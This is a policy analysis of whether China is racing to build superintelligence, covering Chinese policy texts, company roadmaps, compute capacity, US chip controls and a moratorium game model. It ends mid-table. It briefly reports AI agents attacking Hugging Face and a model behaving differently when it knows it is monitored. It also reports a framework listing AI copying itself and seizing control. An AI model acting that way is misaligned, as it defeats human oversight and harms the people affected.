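Step 6 of the argument is that China is trying to build superintelligence first, or soon will be. "China" can mean the Party and the state, the companies or the scientists, and they do not all want the same thing. At least one large Chinese company says openly that it aims to build superintelligence. The government has announced no such goal, and its main AI policies promote the use of AI in factories, schools and offices. The government matters most for step 6, since only it could put the whole country's chips, money and authority behind such a goal.

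### What the state has planned

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the AI+ Initiative, its main policy for spreading AI through the country. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) lists the initiative's six fields as science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The initiative's main targets are for adoption, with AI devices and agents to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

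The science section of the AI+ Initiative includes automated research and engineering, which could matter in a race because a government that pays for AI to design batteries could later use the same tools to develop AI. But automated research is one of dozens of uses in the initiative, alongside care for the elderly and smart homes.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, sets China's priorities up to 2030. Its general passage on AI, quoted in Yang Jianlei's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?", 2026), calls for the country to exploit its plentiful data, complete industrial system and wide range of applications, and to "deepen and expand" AI+. The passage does not set a goal of building AGI.

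In its October 2025 recommendations for the plan, the Party's Central Committee used its most urgent language about chips. It called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in a list of technologies that includes chips and basic software but not AI models. For AI, the committee wanted China to seize the "commanding heights" of industrial applications. China has good reason to want its own chips regardless of superintelligence, since Washington can cut off the foreign ones. But an advocate of racing can fairly reply that chips are also the first thing China would need to race to superintelligence.

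Yang's essay explains some of the thinking behind these priorities. It appeared in *Red Flag Manuscript*, a theory magazine from the publisher of the Party journal *Qiushi*. Essays there are not binding, but the editors would not print an attack on Party policy. Yang writes that people want to extend human abilities with AI, not create a separate "mind". He thinks competition is moving from the size of models to their practical use, where China is strong. He hopes foreign restrictions will stop Chinese developers from copying the West's "brute-force aesthetics" of piling up computing power and electricity, the approach Aschenbrenner expects to produce AGI.

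### What the Chinese term for AGI conveys

A mention of AGI in an official text would also not settle whether China is racing to superintelligence, because the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, is ambiguous. Its first two characters mean "general-purpose" or "in general use", so it can refer to AGI in the strict sense or just to AI with many uses, such as a large language model.

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, the Politburo said that China should attach importance to developing 通用人工智能. Translators can render the term as "AGI", which makes the sentence sound like the start of a race, or as "general-purpose AI", which makes it sound like interest in chatbots. A month later, Beijing's city government published measures to promote 通用人工智能, which dealt mostly with computing power, data and large language models.

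Chinese writers use separate terms for AGI and superintelligence, and they discuss the two in different tones. *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is watching superintelligence"), a dialogue in the Party newspaper *People's Daily* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), opens by contrasting people's enthusiasm for AGI with the way they talk about superintelligence.

A recent example of the looser usage is Fan Yaolin (2026), *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* ("What kind of AGI do we need?"), published in *Guangming Daily*, a Party-controlled national newspaper for educated readers. Fan, who works at a research centre of the industry ministry, argues that society needs AGI only if people can observe what it does, trace responsibility and restrain it. He applies to AGI a lesson from online advertising, where regulators are moving from checking single adverts to tracing whole campaigns. Few people who expected AGI to overturn the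 balance of world power would choose that comparison. Yet Fan takes the technical danger seriously, warning that a model may behave differently when it has information about being monitored and that guardrails added afterwards can fail.

### What the companies say they are building

Alibaba has stated its aim most plainly. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual cloud conference that AGI was now a certainty but only a starting point, and that the goal was superintelligence. In his three-stage roadmap, AI first learns from people and acquires general reasoning, then uses tools to act in the world and assist people, and finally surpasses people through what is in effect recursive self-improvement.

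Alibaba had promised that February to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. By comparison, Meta alone spent about $72 billion on capital investments in 2025. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and most of its customers want a cheaper way to answer emails or run a warehouse. Wu told them in his speech that AI would become the next operating system and that they would need a giant cloud to run it. He may well believe in superintelligence, but he also had a commercial reason to talk about it.

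DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was AGI. He said that its problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money, and that Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever. Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University and whose investors include local government funds, has also described AGI as its goal.

In 2026, Chinese developers began to speak openly about AI that improves itself. In March, Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's AI model development, told the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year and that there was already a workable path to it. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that policymakers and investors packed the room, so Chinese officials have heard the idea from their own engineers. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs,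 2026) reports that by November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

A company that wants AI to train its next model does not necessarily expect an intelligence explosion. It might want this because engineers are expensive, and be content if its models got 20% better each year. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Their behaviour last September fits this. Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman were all calling for slower development, while *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) notes that Chinese technology bosses stayed quiet about runaway AI. Wu's roadmap is an exception, at least in words.

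Chinese companies are also less free than American ones to pursue such a goal on their own. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market launch of the financial company Ant Group two days before it was due, after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in public. The launch would have been the largest in history. If a company seemed close to building something more powerful than the Party, it could expect the state to take it over or stop it.

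### How much computing power China has, and who controls it

Chinese companies have far less hardware than their stated goals would require. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If both sites used their chips equally well, a training run that took three months in Tennessee would take about three and a half years at Horinger. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work for the same power.

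The comparison covers one site in each country, and Chinese companies can spread work over several sites or rent chips abroad. But the gap is similar in Kahl's national figures, where American companies have about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies have 10%.

The Chinese government could partly make up for this by pooling the country's existing chips in a single project. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies in each country share the national total equally, so that each American company has 14% of the world's computing power and each Chinese company has 2%. If Beijing pooled everything, the Chinese project would have 10%. That is more than two thirds of what each American company has, up from a seventh.

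No public evidence shows that Beijing has pooled the country's chips to work on one model. Since 2022 it has steered new data centres towards eight regional hubs, including one in Inner Mongolia, and it is linking them so that customers in one province can buy capacity in another. Some local governments give small firms vouchers for renting computing power. These policies influence where the data centres are and help more people use them, but they do not combine the chips for a single model. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance still run their own clusters and compete for customers.

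Pooling chips would also be difficult, because chips of different makes in distant provinces work badly together on one training run. More than 500 million people in China used AI products as of June 2026, so the government would have to take chips away from services that they and their employers rely on. Doing so would show how much it valued superintelligence.

### What the scientists want

Some Chinese scientists have called for a national race to AGI. In 2023 Zhu Songchun, who directs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, proposed that China treat AGI as today's "two bombs, one satellite". The original programme gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite in the 1960s and 1970s, so his proposal was close to an appeal for a Chinese Manhattan Project. In 2025 the State Council issued its AI+ policy instead.

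Zhu has also long criticised the belief that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. His July 2026 speech, published as *朱松纯两万字演讲* (朱, 2026), looked back critically on the AI boom and argued for intellectual independence. If the government took up his proposal, it might not pay for the data centres that Americans would be watching for.

Other leading scientists don't want anyone to build superintelligence yet. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban until the public wants superintelligence and scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Officials consult both groups of scientists, but neither group decides what the government funds.

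### How official language changed in late 2026

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable, and compared it to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. An article on Qiushi's website, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) ("Let AI, this fine steed, run both fast and steadily"), explained that speed without stability is a gamble and that stability without speed is stagnation. Officials have kept to this formula since.

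A week later the same website published Zhong Yan (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), in response to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The article retells Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the Earth into paper clips, and cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10% to 20% chance of escaping control completely. Zhong concludes that more and more people consider the risk real, but that refusing to develop AI is certainly not the answer. He blames the American preference for leaving AI to the market.

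On 13 September, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, described a different set of dangers in a magazine published by the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) lists his six risks in Chinese. Chen puts political security first. He writes that hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict cheaply and in bulk, and calls this a direct threat to China's political system and ideology. The next two risks are cyberattacks, where he names Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and spying and data leaks. The other three are foreign restrictions on technology, disruption to social order, and changes in warfare.

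The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) points out that human extinction is not among the risks Chen names. Chen runs the civilian intelligence service, so he naturally writes about subversion and spies. His essay is good evidence of what worries his ministry, but weaker evidence of what the whole leadership thinks about superintelligence.

Advocates of racing can also cite parts of it. In Cowhig's translation, Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and repeats Xi's aim of seizing the initiative in global technological competition. He also writes that whoever uses algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield, which is a much weaker claim than that AI would bring lasting dominance. His remedies include a platform for monitoring AI risks, faster legislation, and more research on chips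 and software, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

That same week, Beijing also dismissed American proposals to slow AI down, Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. This refusal doesn't prove that China is racing, because a government would also refuse if it thought its country was behind, or that the proposal was a trick to keep it behind.

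Further down the hierarchy, Yu Yongjie (2026) wrote a comment in *Beijing Youth Daily* titled *最该被恐惧的，是手握"致命武器"的人* ("The people to fear most are those holding the 'deadly weapon'"). Yu describes superintelligence as something that American companies insist on building, and says Chinese people worry less because they trust a strong state to correct any force that threatens society. An opinion column in a city newspaper is poor evidence of secret policy, but it does suggest that the paper's editors were comfortable presenting superintelligence as a foreign obsession.

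The strongest statement came on 16 November in *Qiushi* itself, the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee. The journal often prints Xi's speeches, and officials read it to learn the Party's line. According to jacquesthibs, the statement warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what humans expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

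It used the phrase 智能爆发. 爆发 can mean an eruption or a burst, and some Chinese readers took the phrase to mean only a burst of progress. The more common translation of Good's term is 智能爆炸, which clearly refers to an explosion. But the warning about human survival is alarming on either reading.

Similar ideas had appeared in China before the *Qiushi* article. In September 2024 a national standards committee published a framework for AI safety that mentioned AI gathering resources, copying itself and trying to seize control from humans. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that American researchers were warning about. In November the ideas appeared in a higher-ranking publication. Some readers may still treat the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of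 policy, and it does not call for slowing down.

A leader who accepts that an intelligence explosion is possible accepts step 2 of the argument for racing, but if he also believes it could kill everyone, he has a strong reason not to start one. So the article makes it harder to claim that China's leaders have never considered superintelligence, but it doesn't show whether they would race to build it.

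### Four readings of the evidence

The state's plans are easiest to explain if China is not racing to superintelligence. Officials fund factories, hospitals and chips, and they leave most of the computing power with companies that sell services. But the plans are old by the standards of AI, which weakens this reading. The State Council wrote its AI+ plan before the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, and a government can change its goals before it revises a five-year plan.

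China might instead be racing, but with too few chips for the effort to be visible. This would explain Alibaba's roadmap, Liang's complaint about the embargo and the small size of Horinger. But a government that was racing and short of chips should take every chip it can get, and in September 2025 Chinese regulators told several large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Officials would hardly have done that if they thought the race would be over in two years, but they might if they expected it to last fifteen, because each order Nvidia loses could go to Huawei.

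China may instead be following closely, ready to start racing if it needs to. Yang admits that Chinese developers are used to "following" innovation, though he considers this a weakness. Following is cheap, since the leader pays for the failed experiments. It also works well while progress is steady, but it would stop working if American research sped up so sharply that a lead of a few months amounted to years of progress at the earlier pace. The Chinese government would then have to decide quickly whether to pool the country's existing chips, which might take months, because new chip factories would take years. Critics of the race story fear that American talk of winning could provoke China to start racing sooner.

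The last possibility is that China is racing in secret. Official documents are weak evidence against this. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance of a secret programme, and that published plans would omit superintelligence 95% of the time if there were no programme and perhaps 90% of the time if there were one. If the plans don't mention superintelligence, the analyst should lower the estimate only to about 9.5%.

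China would find it hard to hide an AI programme large enough to compete with American companies. The programme would need a great many chips, which China is short of, and their absence from ordinary data centres would be noticeable. Large construction projects are also hard to hide. In 2021 independent researchers using commercial satellite pictures found more than 200 unannounced missile silos being built in China's western deserts. A small secret laboratory could go undetected, but it would have little chance of winning the race.

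Overall, the evidence suggests that the Chinese state is not racing to superintelligence now. We can't tell from it whether the state intends to switch from following to racing later, because until something forced a decision, a country that was waiting would look much the same as one that would never race.

### What would tell the readings apart

Two especially revealing events would be a large increase in the supply of foreign chips to China and an American company automating nearly all of its AI research.

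| If China is... | Many more foreign chips arrive | An American company automates AI research |
|---|---|---|
| not racing | Most go to services and industry | Officials spread the new tools and tighten safety rules |
| racing but short of chips | Most go to the largest training runs and to automated research | Companies and officials carry on with an effort already under way |
| following and able to switch | Most go to services, some to catching up | The state pools chips within months |
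| racing in secret | Some disappear from known data centres | Little changes in public, though Chinese models may improve unexpectedly |

The act that would most clearly refute the view that China is not racing would be an order from Beijing making Alibaba, Tencent and other companies hand over much of their computing power to one project to automate AI research. An order given while American companies still relied on human researchers would suggest that China was already racing, whereas one given soon after an American company had stopped relying on them would suggest that China had been following and had then switched to racing.

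Beijing might not publish such an order, but it would have trouble hiding the effects. Alibaba might ration its cloud customers or raise prices sharply. Well-known researchers from rival companies might stop publishing and move to the same city. Any one of these could have an innocent cause, such as a chip shortage or a good job offer. It would be much harder to find an innocent explanation for several of them within a few months, along with an enormous new electricity supply to one site.

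## Has the race story changed what governments and companies do?

China does not seem to be racing to superintelligence, but influential Americans have talked for years as if it were. Critics say this talk has changed American policy and, through it, Chinese policy. The talk is well documented, but there is much less evidence that it determined American policy, and hardly any that it has pushed China towards superintelligence.

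### Tracing the story's influence

"When the Chips Are Down", a paper posted by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors in April 2026, is the most detailed attempt to trace that influence. It follows technology companies, investors and foundations from 2017 onwards, using testimony to Congress, advertisements, lobbying papers, government contracts and the careers of officials. One of the four also set out much of the history in *Transformer*.

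The people and organisations they name fall into two groups. Those with influence under President Biden mostly wanted to keep advanced chips from China. They included Eric Schmidt, Anthropic, Open Philanthropy, and two research organisations it funded, RAND and CSET. Those with influence under President Trump mostly want fewer rules at home. They include his former adviser David Sacks, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and people close to the investor Peter Thiel.

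The paper documents what these people said, what they asked for and how they stood to gain. Aschenbrenner, for example, started an investment fund soon after publishing his essay, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. But the paper has to infer influence, mostly from the order of events and from who knew whom. If lobbyists mention China in nine campaigns out of ten, about nine in ten successful campaigns will have mentioned it even if the argument never changed anybody's mind.

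Shakeel Hashim, one of the authors, edits Transformer, whose main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation also funds the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist. They are therefore criticising their own backer, which makes that part of the account more credible. But Ó hÉigeartaigh has warned about talk of an AI race since 2017, so he already had a position on the question.

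### From China's plan to the first chip controls

In July 2017 China's State Council published its plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American companies soon began to cite it. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and the think tank CSIS ran a sponsored article in The Atlantic that described a contest at least as important as the space race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

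Sam Altman reportedly told a stronger version in private. According to the New Yorker, he began warning American intelligence officials in 2017 that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way in China, and wanted the government to give OpenAI billions of dollars to keep up. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* recounts that when officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things." One official investigated the claim and concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme.

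The account relies on unnamed officials. If it is accurate, someone used the race story to ask for money, the officials checked it, and the request failed. OpenAI got its next billion dollars from Microsoft in 2019.

The story had more success through the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up in 2018 with Schmidt as chairman. In 2021 the commission warned that the United States was not ready to compete with China. It asked for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties with AI companies, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's budget request for AI then more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The AI Now Institute notes that the commission's leaders continued their work at a privately funded successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project.

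In October 2022 the Commerce Department cut off China's access to the best AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100, and to much of the equipment for making them. Transformer, citing WIRED, attributes the key work on these controls to a few officials. They included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked for Schmidt's commission, and Tarun Chhabra, who later argued for tighter controls on behalf of Anthropic.

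These careers show that some officials knew the arguments about superintelligence, but not that they acted on them. According to Transformer, the belief that AGI was close and would bring lasting dominance spread among policymakers after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the controls. That belief therefore explains later rules better than the first one.

The closest thing to testimony from the people involved is a January 2025 Axios report, which Amadori and colleagues quote. Axios wrote that Biden's senior officials had been blunt in private about planning every move to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch", and had "basically said" that nothing else mattered. But Axios was paraphrasing unnamed officials, who may have meant AI in general.

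The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued the same month, is better evidence. It would have required licences for advanced chips around the world and controlled exports of some models' weights. Officials would have had good reason to control weights if they thought a finished model could itself decide the contest, but little reason if they cared only about the chips in Chinese weapons.

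### Would the controls have come anyway?

Defenders of the controls say the rules responded to ordinary military concerns. In *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, Becher says the 2022 rules were meant to keep powerful chips from China's armed forces and surveillance agencies. A president who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could still want that, because the same chips can simulate missiles, process drone images and help hackers, and because the United States and China might fight over Taiwan.

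The history supports this defence. In 2015, when few people in Washington were talking about superintelligence, the United States stopped Intel from supplying chips for Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. The government suspected that China was using such machines for nuclear weapons research. It blacklisted more Chinese supercomputing organisations in 2019 and 2021.

The military argument explains why the controls exist better than it explains their scope, which covers companies that run search engines and online shops as well as weapons laboratories. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes an effort to limit Chinese companies' ability to develop frontier models for "military and civilian purposes". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also describes the aim as slowing Chinese companies'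 work on advanced models.

Defenders of the ban can answer that Chinese companies have to help the army if the government tells them to, so an exemption for civilian buyers would be a loophole. That justifies a ban covering all of China, but it is a weaker justification for the Diffusion Rule's caps on sales to countries such as Switzerland and Poland, although smuggling gave Washington some reason to worry about third countries.

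The US would probably have imposed some chip controls without the race story. There is moderate evidence that the story made the controls wider in the last two years of the Biden administration, and weak evidence that it did so in October 2022.

### One story, opposite policies

In July 2024, the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's main executive order on AI. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, in January 2025, the same day that DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks said that the model proved Trump right, but he was justifying a decision that Trump had already made.

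The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens by saying that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It calls for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more AI in government, especially in the Pentagon. Yet Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The plan is strong evidence that officials used the language of a race to justify policy, but weak evidence that they believed in a race to superintelligence.

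Biden's officials had cited competition with China as a reason to withhold chips, and Trump's officials have cited it as a reason to sell them. The rules have changed direction several times:

| Date | Change | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on the best AI chips and much chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Ban extended to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China | Tighter |
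| December 2024 | More limits on chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule issued | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Sales of Nvidia's H20 chip halted | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Diffusion Rule abandoned | Looser |
| July and August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, for a 15% fee | Looser |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Sales of the stronger H200 allowed case by case | Looser |
| May 2026 | Guidance that Chinese-owned companies abroad need licences too | Tighter |
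| November 2026 | Licences required for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

The race story can justify either policy, so it does not determine which one a government chooses. Becher notes that the H20 reversal followed intense lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

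By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and similar chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that 150,000 of these were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon has identified both companies as having ties to the Chinese military. The approvals are hard to reconcile with a race to superintelligence, and also with the claim that the controls are simply about military security.

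The immediate cause of the latest tightening had little to do with superintelligence. Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Days later the Commerce Department issued its new rule. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), described the rule as a sign of the affair's influence on policy. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have held back earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

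The new rule is strict about chips, requiring a licence for those going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies computing power equal to more than about 760 H200s. But it formally abolishes the Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights, which a government racing to superintelligence would probably keep.

### What the companies' lobbying achieved

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made AI companies test their most powerful models for safety. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how they were used. He did not mention China. A year later he signed a milder safety law. The campaign may have influenced him, but nobody has shown that its claims about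 China did.

In its March 2025 comments on the planned AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal. The company wanted more data centres, more use of AI in government, and freedom to train on copyrighted work. The finished plan supported the first two but did not address copyright. Many companies and officials favour building data centres and using AI in government, so OpenAI might have got support for both without mentioning China.

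A Senate vote showed the limits of the race argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, as saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, as saying that "we want to win against China". Cruz wanted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, partly to beat China. Cantwell helped lead the opposition, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from a budget bill. In December, Trump pursued a similar aim by executive order, again citing a race.

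Companies have also cited the contest to explain their own policy changes. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons. When it dropped the promise in February 2025, its executives cited a global competition for AI leadership and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". Google may also have had a financial motive, since military contracts are worth a lot of money. Scale AI, whose chief executive warned Congress about Chinese spending on AI, won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022.

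Companies drop the race argument when it no longer suits them. OpenAI has stopped pushing for controls on chip sales to China, according to congressional aides and lobbyists cited in *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026). In January 2025, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Two months later he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence (Semafor, 2025). The two positions are compatible, since a country can compete for the best military AI without trying to build superintelligence first.

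### How China responded

Chinese policy responds to events abroad. In 2016 and 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London-based laboratory DeepMind, beat the world's best players of the board game Go. Two professors who had advised China's government on its 2017 plan told the New York Times that the victory was a kind of Sputnik moment for China. Critics of the race story need testimony like this about the effect of American talk of a race, rather than the effect of a foreign success.

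There is also good evidence that China has reacted to American restrictions. After Chinese announcements of new supercomputers repeatedly drew American sanctions, China released less information about them, and in 2022 it stopped submitting machines to the Top500, the public ranking of the world's fastest. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes the change mainly to fear of further sanctions. With less information about what China is building, Americans can more easily imagine a hidden race.

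China began trying to make its own chips well before the controls. It set up a national chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and a second in 2019 with about 204 billion. The third, in May 2024, raised 344 billion, about as much as the first two together. The controls gave Beijing an obvious reason to spend more, but it already wanted to depend less on foreign chips.

American officials' remarks seem to have influenced Chinese policy at least once. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that the United States would sell China only its fourth-best chips, so that Chinese developers would get "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders found this insulting, and that Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip. Regulators also summoned Nvidia over claims that the chip could be tracked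 or disabled remotely, which the company denied. An analysis published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025) predicted that China would push harder for self-sufficiency whether or not the claims were true.

Loosening the controls did not quickly undo the damage. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reported that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China by July 2026. Beijing had been warning companies against American chips, perhaps because Washington had changed the rules so often that buyers could not count on deliveries.

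Rhodium Group describes American controls and Chinese responses as a snowball effect. In late September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, including special scrutiny of sales for use in advanced chips and in AI with military uses. Both governments suspended these measures after Trump met Xi at the end of October. This exchange fits a security dilemma very well, but the two sides were bargaining over supplies, and neither needed to believe in superintelligence to act as it did.

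Chinese companies also adapted by building models that need less computing power. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes this as a response to the controls, which raised the cost of developing AI in China. The change makes Chinese companies stronger competitors, but it is not a state programme to build superintelligence.

The Action Plan is the best test so far of whether American talk of a race provokes China to join one. Three days after it came out, China's premier proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. A month later the State Council published its AI+ policy, which promotes ordinary uses of AI. China had been preparing that policy since at least 2024, so it was not simply a reply to the plan. The most direct evidence of any harm is still the Chinese participant's complaint in Shanghai that the plan had made it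 harder to argue for safety guardrails.

Timing alone can also make a decision look like a response to a rival when it isn't. Amadori and colleagues mention the Bank of China's promise of one trillion yuan for the AI industry, made in the same week of January 2025 that OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, their plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. The promise was probably not a reply to Stargate, because a state bank is unlikely to have designed a five-year programme in the two days between the announcements.

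There is therefore strong evidence that American restrictions changed Chinese policy, but only weak evidence that the race story moved China towards superintelligence. The story could still have affected Chinese policy indirectly if it made the restrictions broader.

### The missile gap, 1957–1961

Historians know much more about the missile gap than anyone outside government knows about recent AI policy, because officials have since described their decisions and the files are open. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. In November the Gaither Report, written by a committee of American experts, warned of a coming Soviet lead. Some official estimates then predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles by 1960 or 1961. In 1961 it had only about four ready to fire, while the United States had around 40.

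Nikita Khrushchev helped spread the false story by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Critics of the AI race story say it is almost entirely American, so the cases differ in this respect.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, but the build-up continued. Some White House advisers thought about 450 of the new Minuteman missiles would be enough, but McNamara reportedly said that 950 was the smallest number he could defend in Congress. The United States deployed 1,000. If that account is right, the missile-gap story shaped policy through what Congress expected, even after senior officials had stopped believing it. An American president who privately doubted that China was racing could face the same pressure.

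In a 1967 speech, McNamara said that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known what the Soviet Union planned to build. He explained the extra missiles as insurance against what Soviet factories could have produced, an argument much like Aschenbrenner's about what China will do once it takes AGI seriously. He also thought that the Soviet build-up of the 1960s was partly a reaction to the American one. The speech is good evidence about American policy, since McNamara had made the decisions, but his view of Soviet motives was an informed guess.

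### The bomb after the German threat

Fear of a German atomic bomb helped start the Manhattan Project, but the project continued after that fear had faded. In 1942 German leaders decided not to attempt a full-scale bomb programme because they expected it to take too long to affect the war. In November 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left soon afterwards because his reason for joining had gone, but almost everyone else stayed. The United States tested the bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered, and used it against Japan in August.

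By then the United States had other reasons to continue the project. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan, some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union, and the government had spent nearly $2 billion. If the United States had learned earlier that Germany had no bomb, it might not have started the project, but by this point the news was not enough to end it.

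AI has even more momentum of this kind. In its peak year, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of America's economic output. The same share today would be roughly $125 billion, and the largest American technology companies together already invest more than that each year, mostly to compete with one another. They would still have customers and rivals, and so reasons to keep investing, if the US government concluded that China was not racing.

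## Can the United States and China slow down together?

A government that fears superintelligence may still think it has to keep developing it in case its rival does. The American Enterprise Institute used this argument in October 2025 against a public call to prohibit superintelligence. It warned that if the United States stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and cited Alibaba's roadmap as a sign that China would continue.

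Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, quote this objection and test it with game theory. They find that a moratorium can be in each state's interest if its leaders think losing control of AI would be bad enough. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the call for a prohibition, but anyone can check their formulas.

### The moratorium model

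In the model, two states each decide once whether to race or pause. One of them then builds superintelligence. If it keeps control, it gets a payoff of 1 and the other state gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. At *W* = 1, the other state gets nothing. If the winner loses control, both states lose *C*, which can be much larger than 1. The winner has a 15% chance of losing control if it raced and no chance if it paused.

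Racing also makes a state more likely to win. In the paper's first example, the winner takes everything and a small advantage in speed matters a lot. Two equally capable states then have even chances if they make the same choice, but a state that races against one that pauses wins 82% of the time. The paper's formula gives these payoffs to each state:

| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
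| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
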